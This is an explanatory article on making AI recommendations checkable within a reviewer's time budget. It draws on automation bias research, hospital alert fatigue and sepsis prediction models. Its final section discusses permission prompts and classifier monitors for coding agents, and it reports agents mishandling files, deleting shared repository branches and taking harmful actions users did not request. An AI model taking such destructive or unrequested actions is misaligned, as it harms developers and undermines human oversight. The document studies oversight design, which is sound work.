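# Designing AI recommendations that a person can check in a few minutes

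## What it means to check a recommendation in the time available

Many AI systems make recommendations that a person then accepts, rejects or passes to a colleague. The organisation that runs such a system counts that person's approval as its safeguard. The safeguard works only if the person can tell wrong recommendations from right ones in the time the job allows, often a few minutes and sometimes a few seconds. This person is the reviewer, and her time budget is the time she can in practice spend on one item. Checking a recommendation means gathering evidence, beyond the system's own claim, about whether it is right.

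In an invented case, a doctor on night duty has four minutes to check an AI recommendation to stop dabigatran, a blood thinner that leaves the body mainly through the kidneys. The patient is an 80-year-old man she has never met. If she wrongly rejects the advice, the drug may build up in his blood and cause a bleed, but if she wrongly follows it, he loses his protection against a stroke.

### Three ways to present the same verdict

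If the screen shows only "Stop dabigatran", the person checking it has nothing to test. She can either rely on the system's general reputation or open the notes and work out the whole question herself.

It might instead show the verdict with a fluent paragraph about the patient's age, his declining kidney function and the risk of bleeding in older people. The paragraph reads like a note from a careful colleague, but most of it would be true of many men of 80. She can agree with every sentence and still not know whether this man should stop the drug, and reading it takes perhaps one of her four minutes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026), which proposes a protocol for accountants who work with AI, warns that a fluent rationale may contain unsupported claims and asks for evidence that a reviewer can inspect.

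Or the screen might show the verdict with one lab value and one rule: kidney clearance of 29 millilitres per minute in this morning's sample, and a hospital rule against dabigatran below 30. She then has two things to look up, and she knows where to find each. If the lab record shows 59, the rule doesn't apply and she can reject the recommendation. The system may be equally accurate in all three versions, but this one makes that kind of error much easier to find.

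### What the word "checking" covers

People use "check" for at least five activities, which differ in how long they take and which errors they can expose. The times given here come from the invented case.

The most thorough way for a doctor to check a recommendation about dabigatran is to redo the task, reading the notes, the drug chart and the results and deciding as if no recommendation existed. That might take twenty minutes. It can expose almost any error the doctor would not make herself, including facts the system left out, but it uses up the time the system was meant to save.

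Testing the decisive step means finding the point that determines the verdict and checking only that. This takes about thirty seconds when the lab value and the rule are on screen. It exposes a misread number, a result from the wrong patient or a rule that does not exist, but it misses any reason to continue the drug that is recorded elsewhere in the file.

She could also check the advice in an independent source, such as a drug reference, or with the pharmacist, which takes one to three minutes. This is good for catching a false or outdated rule. How well it works depends partly on how independent the source is. Kidney clearance is usually calculated from a blood test, age and weight, so if a nurse typed the wrong weight at admission, the hospital record and the recommendation will match and both be wrong.

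To run a test, she orders a repeat blood sample, which takes her two minutes, and the laboratory reports the result perhaps an hour later. She has time to order the test, but the decision has to wait for the result. A fresh sample can show that the morning's sample was spoiled or out of date, which she could not find out by reading. In software, a test may finish in seconds, which makes this kind of check far more practical.

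The quickest activity is judging plausibility, which means asking whether the advice looks sensible for a man of 80 with poor kidneys. It takes seconds and will catch absurd advice, such as stopping a drug he does not take. But it adds no new evidence about this patient, so strictly speaking it is not checking, and it is least likely to catch errors that resemble good advice. Confidence is also a poor guide. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work less demanding, even in cases where they changed a right answer to a wrong one.

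Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, put the relation between effort and detection into a formula. In one common version, the chance of detecting an error is

φ(s) = 1 − e^(−αs),

where s is the effort spent on checking and α is the reviewer's skill at it. The curve rises steeply and then flattens. Counting effort in minutes, a doctor who would find half of all errors in one minute would find three quarters in two and about 94% in four. Huang and colleagues also assume that each further unit of effort costs more than the last, because reviewers start with obvious errors and only later turn to recomputation, outside sources or an expert.

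These are modelling assumptions, not measurements, and the smooth curve suits some errors better than others. A person who judges only plausibility will not find a mistyped weight in four minutes or in forty, so the choice of check can matter more than the time spent on it.

### When checking costs less than solving

Finding a way through a large maze can take ten minutes, but checking a route that someone else has drawn takes seconds. If the line crosses a wall, anyone can see where, and if it crosses none, it proves that a way out exists. The lab value similarly shows the doctor the one place to look to confirm or refute the stated reason for stopping the drug. Explanations also seem to help when checking is this easy. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that audit software, notes from earlier research that explanations reduce undue reliance when verifying an answer is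 easy compared with solving the task alone.

A small change to the claim makes it harder to check. If the line through the maze is supposed to be the shortest route, tracing it shows only that the line gets through, and the reviewer would also have to rule out shorter routes.

A similar problem arises on the ward if the recommendation rests instead on the statement "no current reason for dabigatran in the file", taken from an AI summary of 300 pages. Every sentence of that summary may be accurate even though it omits a 2019 letter recording a clot in the lung, and nothing in the summary would reveal the omission. A quick search of the file for "clot" is worth doing, but it will fail if the letter is a scanned image or uses another word. To be confident that nothing is missing, the doctor has to read the file, which is most of the work of writing the summary.

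A reader can't check that something is absent by following a pointer to it, as they could if it were present. Even the version with the lab value depends on an unstated claim of absence, that nothing else in the file outweighs the rule. If a second sample taken at noon showed a clearance of 51, the advice would no longer hold, but the doctor would not learn this by confirming the morning's figure.

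People are also less likely to check a recommendation when checking is difficult, since they appear to weigh the effort against the likely gain. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, cite an earlier review which concluded that undue trust grows as automation becomes harder to verify. The effort needed to correct an error also seems to matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and corrected wrong suggestions less often when doing so took extra effort.

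### Terms for what goes wrong

The table defines the basic terms. Its figures are based on a hypothetical case in which the doctor and her colleagues receive 100 recommendations to stop a drug, 10 of which are wrong.

| Term | Meaning | Example on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | Accepting wrong recommendations | The true clearance is 59, and the doctor stops the drug. |
| Underreliance | Rejecting right recommendations | The clearance is 29, but she dismisses the advice because yesterday's was wrong. |
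| Catch rate | The share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects | The doctors reject 6 of the 10 wrong ones: 60%. |
| False rejection rate | The share of right recommendations that the reviewer rejects | They reject 9 of the 90 right ones: 10%. |
| Automation bias | The tendency to follow an automated cue in place of looking for and weighing other evidence | She stops the drug without opening the lab record, one click away. |
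| Base rate | How common the thing looked for is among all items | Wrong recommendations are 10 in 100. |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated confidence and accuracy | Of the recommendations marked "80% sure", 80% prove right. |
| Abstention | The system declines to give a recommendation (deferral, when the case then goes to a person) | "Two kidney results disagree. No recommendation." |

Older papers, such as Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation*, often call overreliance "misuse" and underreliance "disuse". On calibration, the accounting paper cautions that the probability a language model assigns to its next words is not the probability that its conclusion is correct.

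Catch rate and false rejection rate need each other. A doctor who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate and is of no use. The base rate then determines what the two rates amount to in practice. In the table's example the doctors reject 15 recommendations, 9 of them sound. If only 1 recommendation in 100 were wrong and their two rates stayed the same, they would throw out about 16 sound recommendations for every bad one they stopped. (Similar arithmetic governs positive predictive value, the share of warnings that turn out to be true.)

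*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) gives figures from an experiment on a task close to the duty doctor's. The researchers asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe from drug lists for invented patients. Every list included one drug that was dangerous for that patient. In some cases the software flagged that drug, in others it missed it and flagged a safe drug instead, and in the rest the alerts were off.

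When a false alert appeared, the students withheld the safe drug 64.3% of the time (a catch rate of about 36%). They overrode 8.3% of the correct alerts (their false rejection rate). With the alerts off, they withheld a safe drug in only 7.4% of cases, so poor knowledge of pharmacology explains few of the errors they made after false alerts.

A reviewer who accepts wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone, so overreliance is easy to overstate without a comparison to unaided judgments. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes a stricter measure that counts only cases in which a person first judged correctly and then switched to the system's wrong answer.

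### Vigilance and automation bias before modern AI

Researchers who studied factories and cockpits already knew about most of these difficulties. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about industrial process control, where designers automated what they could and left the operator to watch the automation and take over when it failed. Drawing on vigilance experiments that Mackworth published in 1950, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for only about half an hour. Alarms therefore had to watch for rare faults, but someone still had to notice if an alarm broke. Requiring operators to keep a log did not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The accounting paper raises the same concern about compulsory checks of AI output, which can become ceremonial.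 If the doctor had to tick a box on her screen to confirm "kidney function reviewed", she could likewise tick it without reviewing anything.

Bainbridge's other argument applies more directly to AI. Companies install a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only ask whether its decisions seem acceptable, which is again a judgment of plausibility. Bainbridge considered this impossible if the company had installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough.

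She concluded that if a person must monitor the details, the computer has to use methods and criteria the person can follow, at a pace the person can follow, even if that makes it less technically efficient. The lab value with its rule meets that condition, unlike the bare verdict. In a study she cites by Ephrath, performance got worse with computer help because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. A 2010s reassessment, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

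By 2010 there were enough experiments for a synthesis. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, separated two problems that share a root in attention. Complacency is poor monitoring of automation, and it appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Automation bias leads to errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. (The duty doctor commits an error of omission if another patient's dangerous drug produces no recommendation and she leaves it running.)

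Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, and the bias affected teams as well as individuals. Romeo and Conti cite earlier work suggesting that experience may reduce overreliance, though experienced users still show it. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a senior doctor, or one who has taken a course on AI errors, is immune to either problem.

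The prescribing experiment shows that telling people to check can achieve little. The researchers had told the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check in a drug reference built into the software. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, used the logs to see who did. The students took a median of 2 minutes 45 seconds for a list of three drugs and 5 minutes 25 seconds for a list of eight, which is roughly the duty doctor's pace. When the alerts were on but failed to flag the dangerous drug, 15.4% opened its reference page, compared with 47.1% when the alerts were off.

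Among students who saw a false alert, 82.8% of those who did not look up the drug wrongly withheld it, compared with 45.9% of those who did. Part of that gap may only reflect that careful students look things up, since the students chose for themselves whether to look. Unclear or missing information is unlikely to explain the errors among those who looked, because a pharmacist had confirmed that the pages contained clear and sufficient information. Lyell and colleagues compare these errors to the "looking-but-not-seeing" previously reported in other fields, in which people have the evidence in front of them and do not take it in.

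The experiment set no time limit for these students, and the evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people do worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites one study in which people relied more on automation under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less. In the prescribing experiment, neither interruptions nor longer drug lists had a significant effect on the rate of errors.

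## Hospital alerts: why people stop reading warnings

The duty doctor in the dabigatran case had one recommendation to check, but staff on a hospital ward get warnings all day, and most need no action. Some are medication-order alerts, which appear when a doctor orders a drug that clashes with an allergy, another drug or a kidney result. Others come from models that score each patient's risk of sepsis, a response to infection that damages the organs and can kill. The reviewer either acts on the alert or overrides it, usually with one click.

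Alarm fatigue, often called "alert fatigue" in hospitals, occurs when people respond less to warnings because many of them are false, repeated or irrelevant. Researchers usually infer it from a high override rate, but this is weak evidence because a doctor who reads every alert carefully will also override the bad ones. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that said how to tell whether alert fatigue was present.

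### How often doctors override, and how often they are right

In 2006, van der Sijs and three colleagues reviewed the existing studies and found that doctors overrode 49 to 96% of drug safety alerts. The main exception was warnings of a serious overdose, of which doctors overrode about a quarter. The range has hardly changed since. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reports average override rates of 46.2 to 96.2% across 23 studies. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (2025), O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed calculated a pooled override rate of 79.8% for warnings about interactions between two drugs.

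Many overrides are correct. The patient may have taken both drugs together for years, or the allergy on file may be a mistake. In many of the studies Poly and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists or physicians checked the charts to judge whether the overrides were appropriate. The share they approved ranged from 29.4% to 100% and depended heavily on the type of alert. The table shows results from one of these studies, by Nanji and colleagues, on outpatient prescribing between 2009 and 2011. The last column multiplies the override rate by the share of overrides judged inappropriate.

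| Alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Wrongly overridden, as a share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% | about 6% |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | about 5% |
| Two drugs that interact | 60.2% | 12% | about 53% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | about 69% |

Doctors were nearly always right to override allergy alerts. They overrode kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but those overrides were nearly always wrong. A hospital that looked only at override rates would have treated the two as the same problem.

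These judgments are not very reliable, though. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, covered the same three years. Its reviewers accepted 68.2% of 496 overrides of interaction alerts, against 12% in the table, even though they sampled from the 62 clinicians who overrode most. Some of the gap may exist because the practices had already screened out many unimportant alerts, and some because the reviewers applied different standards. "Will monitor" is one of the most common reasons doctors enter for an override, and it is hard to know how many of them went on to monitor the patient.

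There is even less evidence on harm. Three studies in van der Sijs's review recorded adverse events after 2.3%, 2.5% and 6% of overrides. Two of them also assessed whether the events were preventable. One found preventable events after 0.8% of overrides, and the other found none. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues included assessed clinical outcomes.

### Repetition, workload and habit

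Alert fatigue has two common explanations. Clinicians may face too much uninformative material to pick out what matters, which would be a reason to cut useless alerts. Or they may get used to an alert and stop noticing it, which would be a reason to retire old alerts or change how they look.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. Over three and a half years, the software had shown them about 1.27 million reminders (for example, that a flu vaccine was due) and 326,000 drug alerts. The median clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders. The acceptance rate for drug alerts was below 1%, too low to fall much further, so the results for reminders are clearer.

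Clinicians' acceptance rate for reminders was 30% lower, in relative terms, for each additional reminder per visit. If one clinician accepts 20% of her reminders, a similar colleague who sees one more per visit would accept about 14%. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats, which are reminders the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders and nearly a third of drug alerts were repeats. Neither the number of patients a clinician saw nor the number of visits made a measurable difference.

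Ancker and colleagues found little sign of habituation. They followed six newly introduced reminders, and only the one for flu vaccination showed an early peak and then a decline, probably because patients who came late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders is a small sample, however, and in an earlier randomised study they cite, clinicians' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. By contrast, *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) reports on a narrowly targeted alert for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted it 60% of the time in both 2020 and 2024.

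The New York study compared clinicians with one another, so it does not prove that one more reminder would change what a given doctor does. Nobody read the million alerts to see which were useful. Ancker and colleagues instead treated repeated alerts as useless ones, which seems reasonable but is not always right. Clinicians who had overridden a drug alert overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient. This could be fatigue, but they could equally have made up their minds the first time and learned nothing new since. A repeat deserves a fresh look only if something about the patient has changed, such as a fall in kidney function.

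### Why an accurate model gives mostly false warnings

Even a good detector produces mostly false warnings when the condition it detects is rare. For a sepsis alarm, the share of warnings that are false depends on three quantities. Sensitivity, s, is the share of patients with sepsis who trigger the alarm. The false alarm rate, f, is the share of patients without sepsis who trigger it. The base rate, b, is the share of all patients who have sepsis.

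Out of all patients, then, a share s × b has sepsis and sets off the alarm, and a share f × (1 − b) sets it off without having sepsis. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alarms that are true:

PPV = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose 1% of a hospital's 1,000 patients have sepsis, and a model detects it with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false alarm rate. The model flags 9 of the 10 patients with sepsis and about 50 of the 990 without it. Only 9 of the roughly 59 alerts are correct, a PPV of about 15%, or 5.5 false alerts for each true one. At three minutes per alert, staff need nearly three hours to review them all, and only 27 minutes of that goes to patients who have sepsis.

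Raising the sensitivity to 100% would lift the PPV only to 17%. Halving the false alarm rate would lift it to 27%. Using the same model on a group in which 10% of patients have sepsis would lift it to 67%, so the choice of whom to monitor can matter more than the model. (The same arithmetic applies to a coding assistant that asks for approval of every action when few are dangerous.)

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a current model on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. At one threshold, the model had a sensitivity of 82.4% and a false alarm rate of 19.3%, with a base rate of 2.9%. The formula gives a PPV of 11.4%, which matches the measured value. Under a stricter definition of sepsis, which only 1.2% of visits met, the model separated sick patients from the rest better, but its PPV fell to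 6.8%.

### The Epic sepsis model

Dutta and colleagues tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems builds into its hospital record software. The first version came out in 2018 and spread to hundreds of US hospitals. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021) reports that the University of Michigan paused the model's alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

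Andrew Wong and others at Michigan then studied 38,455 hospitalisations in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) and reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Among the patients with sepsis it did identify, only 183 had not already received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert.

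The model's inputs may have been part of the problem. The first version used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so a doctor's suspicion could raise the score. Dutta and colleagues cite an evaluation by Kamran and others in which the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when the researchers kept only predictions made before treatment began. Epic had reported better results. One of the Michigan researchers said in a university press release that the company had defined the onset of sepsis differently and that its analysis was not wrong.

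Epic released the second version in 2022, with a different type of model that each hospital can tune on its own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 visits in four US health systems. It beat the first version at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, its PPV was 13 to 26%, compared with 7 to 14% for the first version. In the cases it caught, the alert came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the site, before clinicians first showed signs of suspecting sepsis. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 organisations still ran the first.

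The model has become much better, but most of its alerts are still false. The proportion depends on how one counts. Counting each hospital stay as one case, Wong and colleagues found one true case for every 4 to 8 alerts. When they counted an alert as true only if sepsis followed within 12 hours, they found one true alert for every 21 to 35. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, made the same comparison in three Boston-area hospitals and found 6 false alerts per true one when counting by patient, and 24 when counting by prediction. Counting by prediction is closer to what a nurse experiences, because she has to deal with each alert as it comes.

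Wong and colleagues recommend muting the alarm for some hours after it sounds to reduce the burden of alerts, though they note that this does not improve accuracy. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC dropped from 0.62 to 0.53. They think this is because patients who later develop sepsis often trigger a false alarm early on, and the mute then covers the hours in which an alarm would have been right. Their result comes from one hospital network and a version without local tuning, so other hospitals may see a smaller drop, but a hospital should test a mute on its own records before switching it on.

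### Responding to the alarm and trusting the silence

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguishes compliance, which is responding when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is relaxing when it is silent. People tend to call both "trust". A nurse who goes to the bedside because of a sepsis alert is complying, and one who skips a check because no alert has appeared is relying. On this account, false alarms make people less likely to respond to an alarm, and missed events make them less likely to relax when it is silent.

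Override rates measure whether staff comply with alerts, but not how much they rely on the software to warn them. The medical students in the prescribing experiment complied with false alerts and also trusted the software when it failed to flag a dangerous drug. A ward could easily end up with the worst combination, in which staff dismiss the alarms they get and also watch patients less closely because they assume the computer would warn them.

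How much a clinician can infer from the absence of an alarm depends on the threshold. Raising it produces fewer false alarms but more missed cases. At the threshold where Wong and colleagues report a PPV of 13 to 26%, the model gave no alarm before sepsis began for four in ten of the sepsis patients they analysed. They also excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour with no blood count available, because the model's scores are unreliable at that point. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. A screen that shows only alarms does not distinguish them from patients the model has scored as low risk.

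### Alarms with more than two levels

A model's score from 0 to 100 gives more information than an alarm that is either on or off. In *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988), Sorkin and colleagues proposed alarms with several levels to indicate how likely the event is. Participants did a tracking task while monitoring a set of numbers for a signal, and an automated monitor used colour or synthetic speech to indicate how likely the signal was. The graded alarms helped people divide their attention between the tasks and did not necessarily add to their mental load.

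Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) compared graded and on-off alarms while participants also did a second task. With the graded alarm, participants reported more trust, complied more with the alerts and did better on both tasks. In some conditions they could also check an alert against the raw data. Checking improved their decisions about alerts with either alarm, but worsened their performance on the other task only with the on-off alarm. Presumably the graded alarm's levels helped people see which alerts were worth checking.

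The sepsis example shows how this could work, using an invented split between red and amber alerts. Suppose 20 of the 58 alerts are red, of which 7 are true, and 38 are amber, of which 2 are true. A nurse with one hour can check all the red alerts and find 7 of the 9 patients. If all 58 alerts looked the same, she would check about a third of them in that hour and find 3 patients on average.

Hospitals more often grade drug alerts by how bad the harm would be than by how likely the alert is to be right. An alert can warn of severe harm and still be irrelevant nearly every time it appears. This may be why severity labels made so little difference in some of the older studies in van der Sijs's review. In one, doctors overrode 89% of high-severity interaction alerts, 96% of medium-severity ones and 85% of low-severity ones.

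### Removing, tiering and redirecting alerts

Deleting useless alerts is the simplest remedy, but its effect on how people respond to the rest can be modest. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital that removed irrelevant drug-interaction alerts, after which the share of alerts that pharmacists overrode fell from 93% to 86%. Acceptance doubled, from 7% to 14%, but some increase is inevitable when the worst alerts are removed, even if nobody reads the others more carefully.

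*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports figures for a hospital with three tiers of alerts. The system intercepted the prescription after 96.9% of mandatory alerts, 54.2% of warnings and 0.99% of reminders. The hospital did not assign alerts to tiers at random, so the differences reflect both the tier and the kind of error. Reminders made up 42% of all alerts but produced only 517 of roughly 41,000 interceptions. The hospital could drop them and lose about 1% of the benefit, provided those 517 prescriptions were not unusually dangerous.

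A high interception rate shows that mandatory alerts stop prescriptions, but not that stopping them was right. Van der Sijs points out that cancelling an order because of an alert can itself be a medication error. If the lab value behind the advice about dabigatran is wrong, a mandatory alert makes the wrong decision harder to avoid.

Some of the better trial evidence supports sending the alert to someone else. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 598 sepsis patients in one emergency department, in which the sepsis flag also automatically notified a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and median days alive and out of hospital in the first 28 rose from 22.5 to 24.1. The design cannot separate the effect of the flag from that of the pharmacist. The same review covers a Thai trial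 in which a sepsis alert raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. Both results cover only patients who had sepsis, so they don't show how false alarms affected everyone else.

Larger claims about mortality have weaker support. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026) reports on a five-hospital study of another sepsis system, TREWS. After adjustment, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours. The study did not randomise clinicians' responses, and clinicians may have confirmed alerts sooner for patients who were easier to diagnose and treat. *From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 22 emergency department studies that found a 19% lower risk of death with sepsis alerts. There is no comparable result for drug-interaction alerts, and the systematic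 review *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* describes their effect on patients as unproven.

### When it is reasonable to ignore a warning

If most alerts are wrong, a doctor who overrides most of them may be doing her job. The study of gene-based painkiller alerts offers good evidence for this. Clinicians overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had taken such drugs before, and the published counts imply that they overrode only about 4% for patients who had not. They were clearly reading the alerts and combining them with what they knew about the patient, although having tolerated a drug once does not prove that the next course is safe.

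Some overrides are the start of a proper check and shouldn't be counted as alarm fatigue. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) describes an alert about high blood pressure in kidney patients that doctors overrode 59.6% of the time. The most common reason they chose was that they would repeat the measurement, which is sensible before changing a prescription.

An alert is worth investigating if the PPV times the benefit of catching a true case exceeds the value of the staff time it takes. At a PPV of 15% and three minutes per alert, staff spend about 20 minutes for each true sepsis case they find, which seems worthwhile for a condition this dangerous. At 21 to 35 alerts per true case, they spend between one and two hours, and a nurse with other sick patients could reasonably hesitate.

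Ancker and colleagues suggest that clinicians may be probability matching, which means responding to about the same share of alerts as tend to be right. This is a poor strategy if the alerts look alike. A nurse who responds to a random 15% of the 58 sepsis alerts will reach one or two of the nine patients. By the comparison above, she should check either all of the alerts or none.

The defence of overriding also fails for some kinds of alert. Van der Sijs reviewed a study of drug doses for patients with kidney disease in which doctors overrode 68% of all alerts. They could tell correct alerts from incorrect ones to some extent, but they still overrode 48% of the correct ones.

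Ray and colleagues argue that comparing how doctors respond to different types of alert helps to identify why they override them. If doctors override every type at a similar rate, whatever its relevance, that would suggest fatigue, and more specific alerts might help. If they wrongly dismiss one type in particular, they may be misjudging that danger, and stating its severity more clearly may do more good. To detect fatigue, Ray and colleagues propose looking for a large and lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline. This takes more work than counting overrides because someone has to review a sample of alerts and judge whether the responses were appropriate.

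## Permission prompts in a coding assistant

A coding agent is an AI system that works through a programming task by itself, reading the project, editing files and running commands on the developer's computer. Because a command can delete work or send private data elsewhere, many agents ask the developer for permission first. Like alarm fatigue, approval fatigue sets in when she has seen so many requests that she stops paying attention to what she approves. Perplexity and Anthropic both regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

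### What the developer sees

In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. It runs a fixed set of read-only commands, such as listing a folder, without asking. A typical prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command (npm test) and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The developer can answer yes, no, or yes and don't ask again for commands that begin the same way. The last option saves a rule for later sessions in the same project.

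This prompt has the same weakness as the bare verdict "Stop dabigatran". It names an action, and the developer has to work out what it would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The same study examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports fit both).

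*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that a command sometimes doesn't contain the information needed to judge whether it is safe. Whether it is safe to upload a file may depend on what the agent wrote into it ten steps earlier. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Prompts for file edits can be more informative because they may show the proposed changes. Similarly, a prompt for a delete command could list the files the command would remove and show whether a backup exists, which a developer could check in seconds.

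### One dangerous command among routine ones

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that a classifier, a second AI model that reviews the agent's actions, would replace most permission prompts by default for its individual and team subscribers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment behind the decision. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt was changed to show a clearly dangerous command, but approving it ran nothing harmful.

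The testers blocked 143 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. The classifier, given the same commands, blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
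| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both a person and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the classifier alone. Even that gain might disappear in practice, because people may read less carefully when they know the classifier is also checking.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. The drop among testers could reflect fatigue or differences between the people compared, since each tester saw only one dangerous command. Those who clicked through prompts fastest may have been the most likely to reach 50, and they would probably have missed the command at any point. Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even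 early on, so fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the misses.

Anthropic did not report how often the testers rejected safe commands, which makes their catch rate harder to interpret. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) does report this for the classifier, which blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions.

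### How far the result applies to real work

Anthropic designed the comparison and published these figures while justifying a product change. With 1,053 testers, chance could have moved the overall catch rate by only about two percentage points either way. How well the result applies to ordinary work is much less certain.

Developers probably check permission prompts more carefully at work than the testers did in the experiment, where they had little to lose. A developer about to change her employer's customer database has more reason to read the prompt, and she knows the project well enough to notice an unfamiliar folder or server.

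The planted text may have had the opposite effect. It was clearly dangerous and did not come from the agent's own work, which should have made it easier to spot. Real mistakes tend to look like part of the task. Anthropic's March article describes an agent that misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. A developer who had asked for a clean-up could easily approve such a deletion.

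Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Using real sessions avoids the artificial setting, but a model graded the harm, and users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

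### What approval rates can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. The high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention, as override rates are in hospitals, because most commands probably should be approved. The experiment is more informative because the researchers knew which command was bad.

There are other signs that developers don't think the prompts are worth their time. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have turned prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users who allow every command that begins with "python". Gomes and McPeak make a similar complaint about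 repeated prompts at Cursor, another coding agent company, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. However, all three companies were promoting automated approval.

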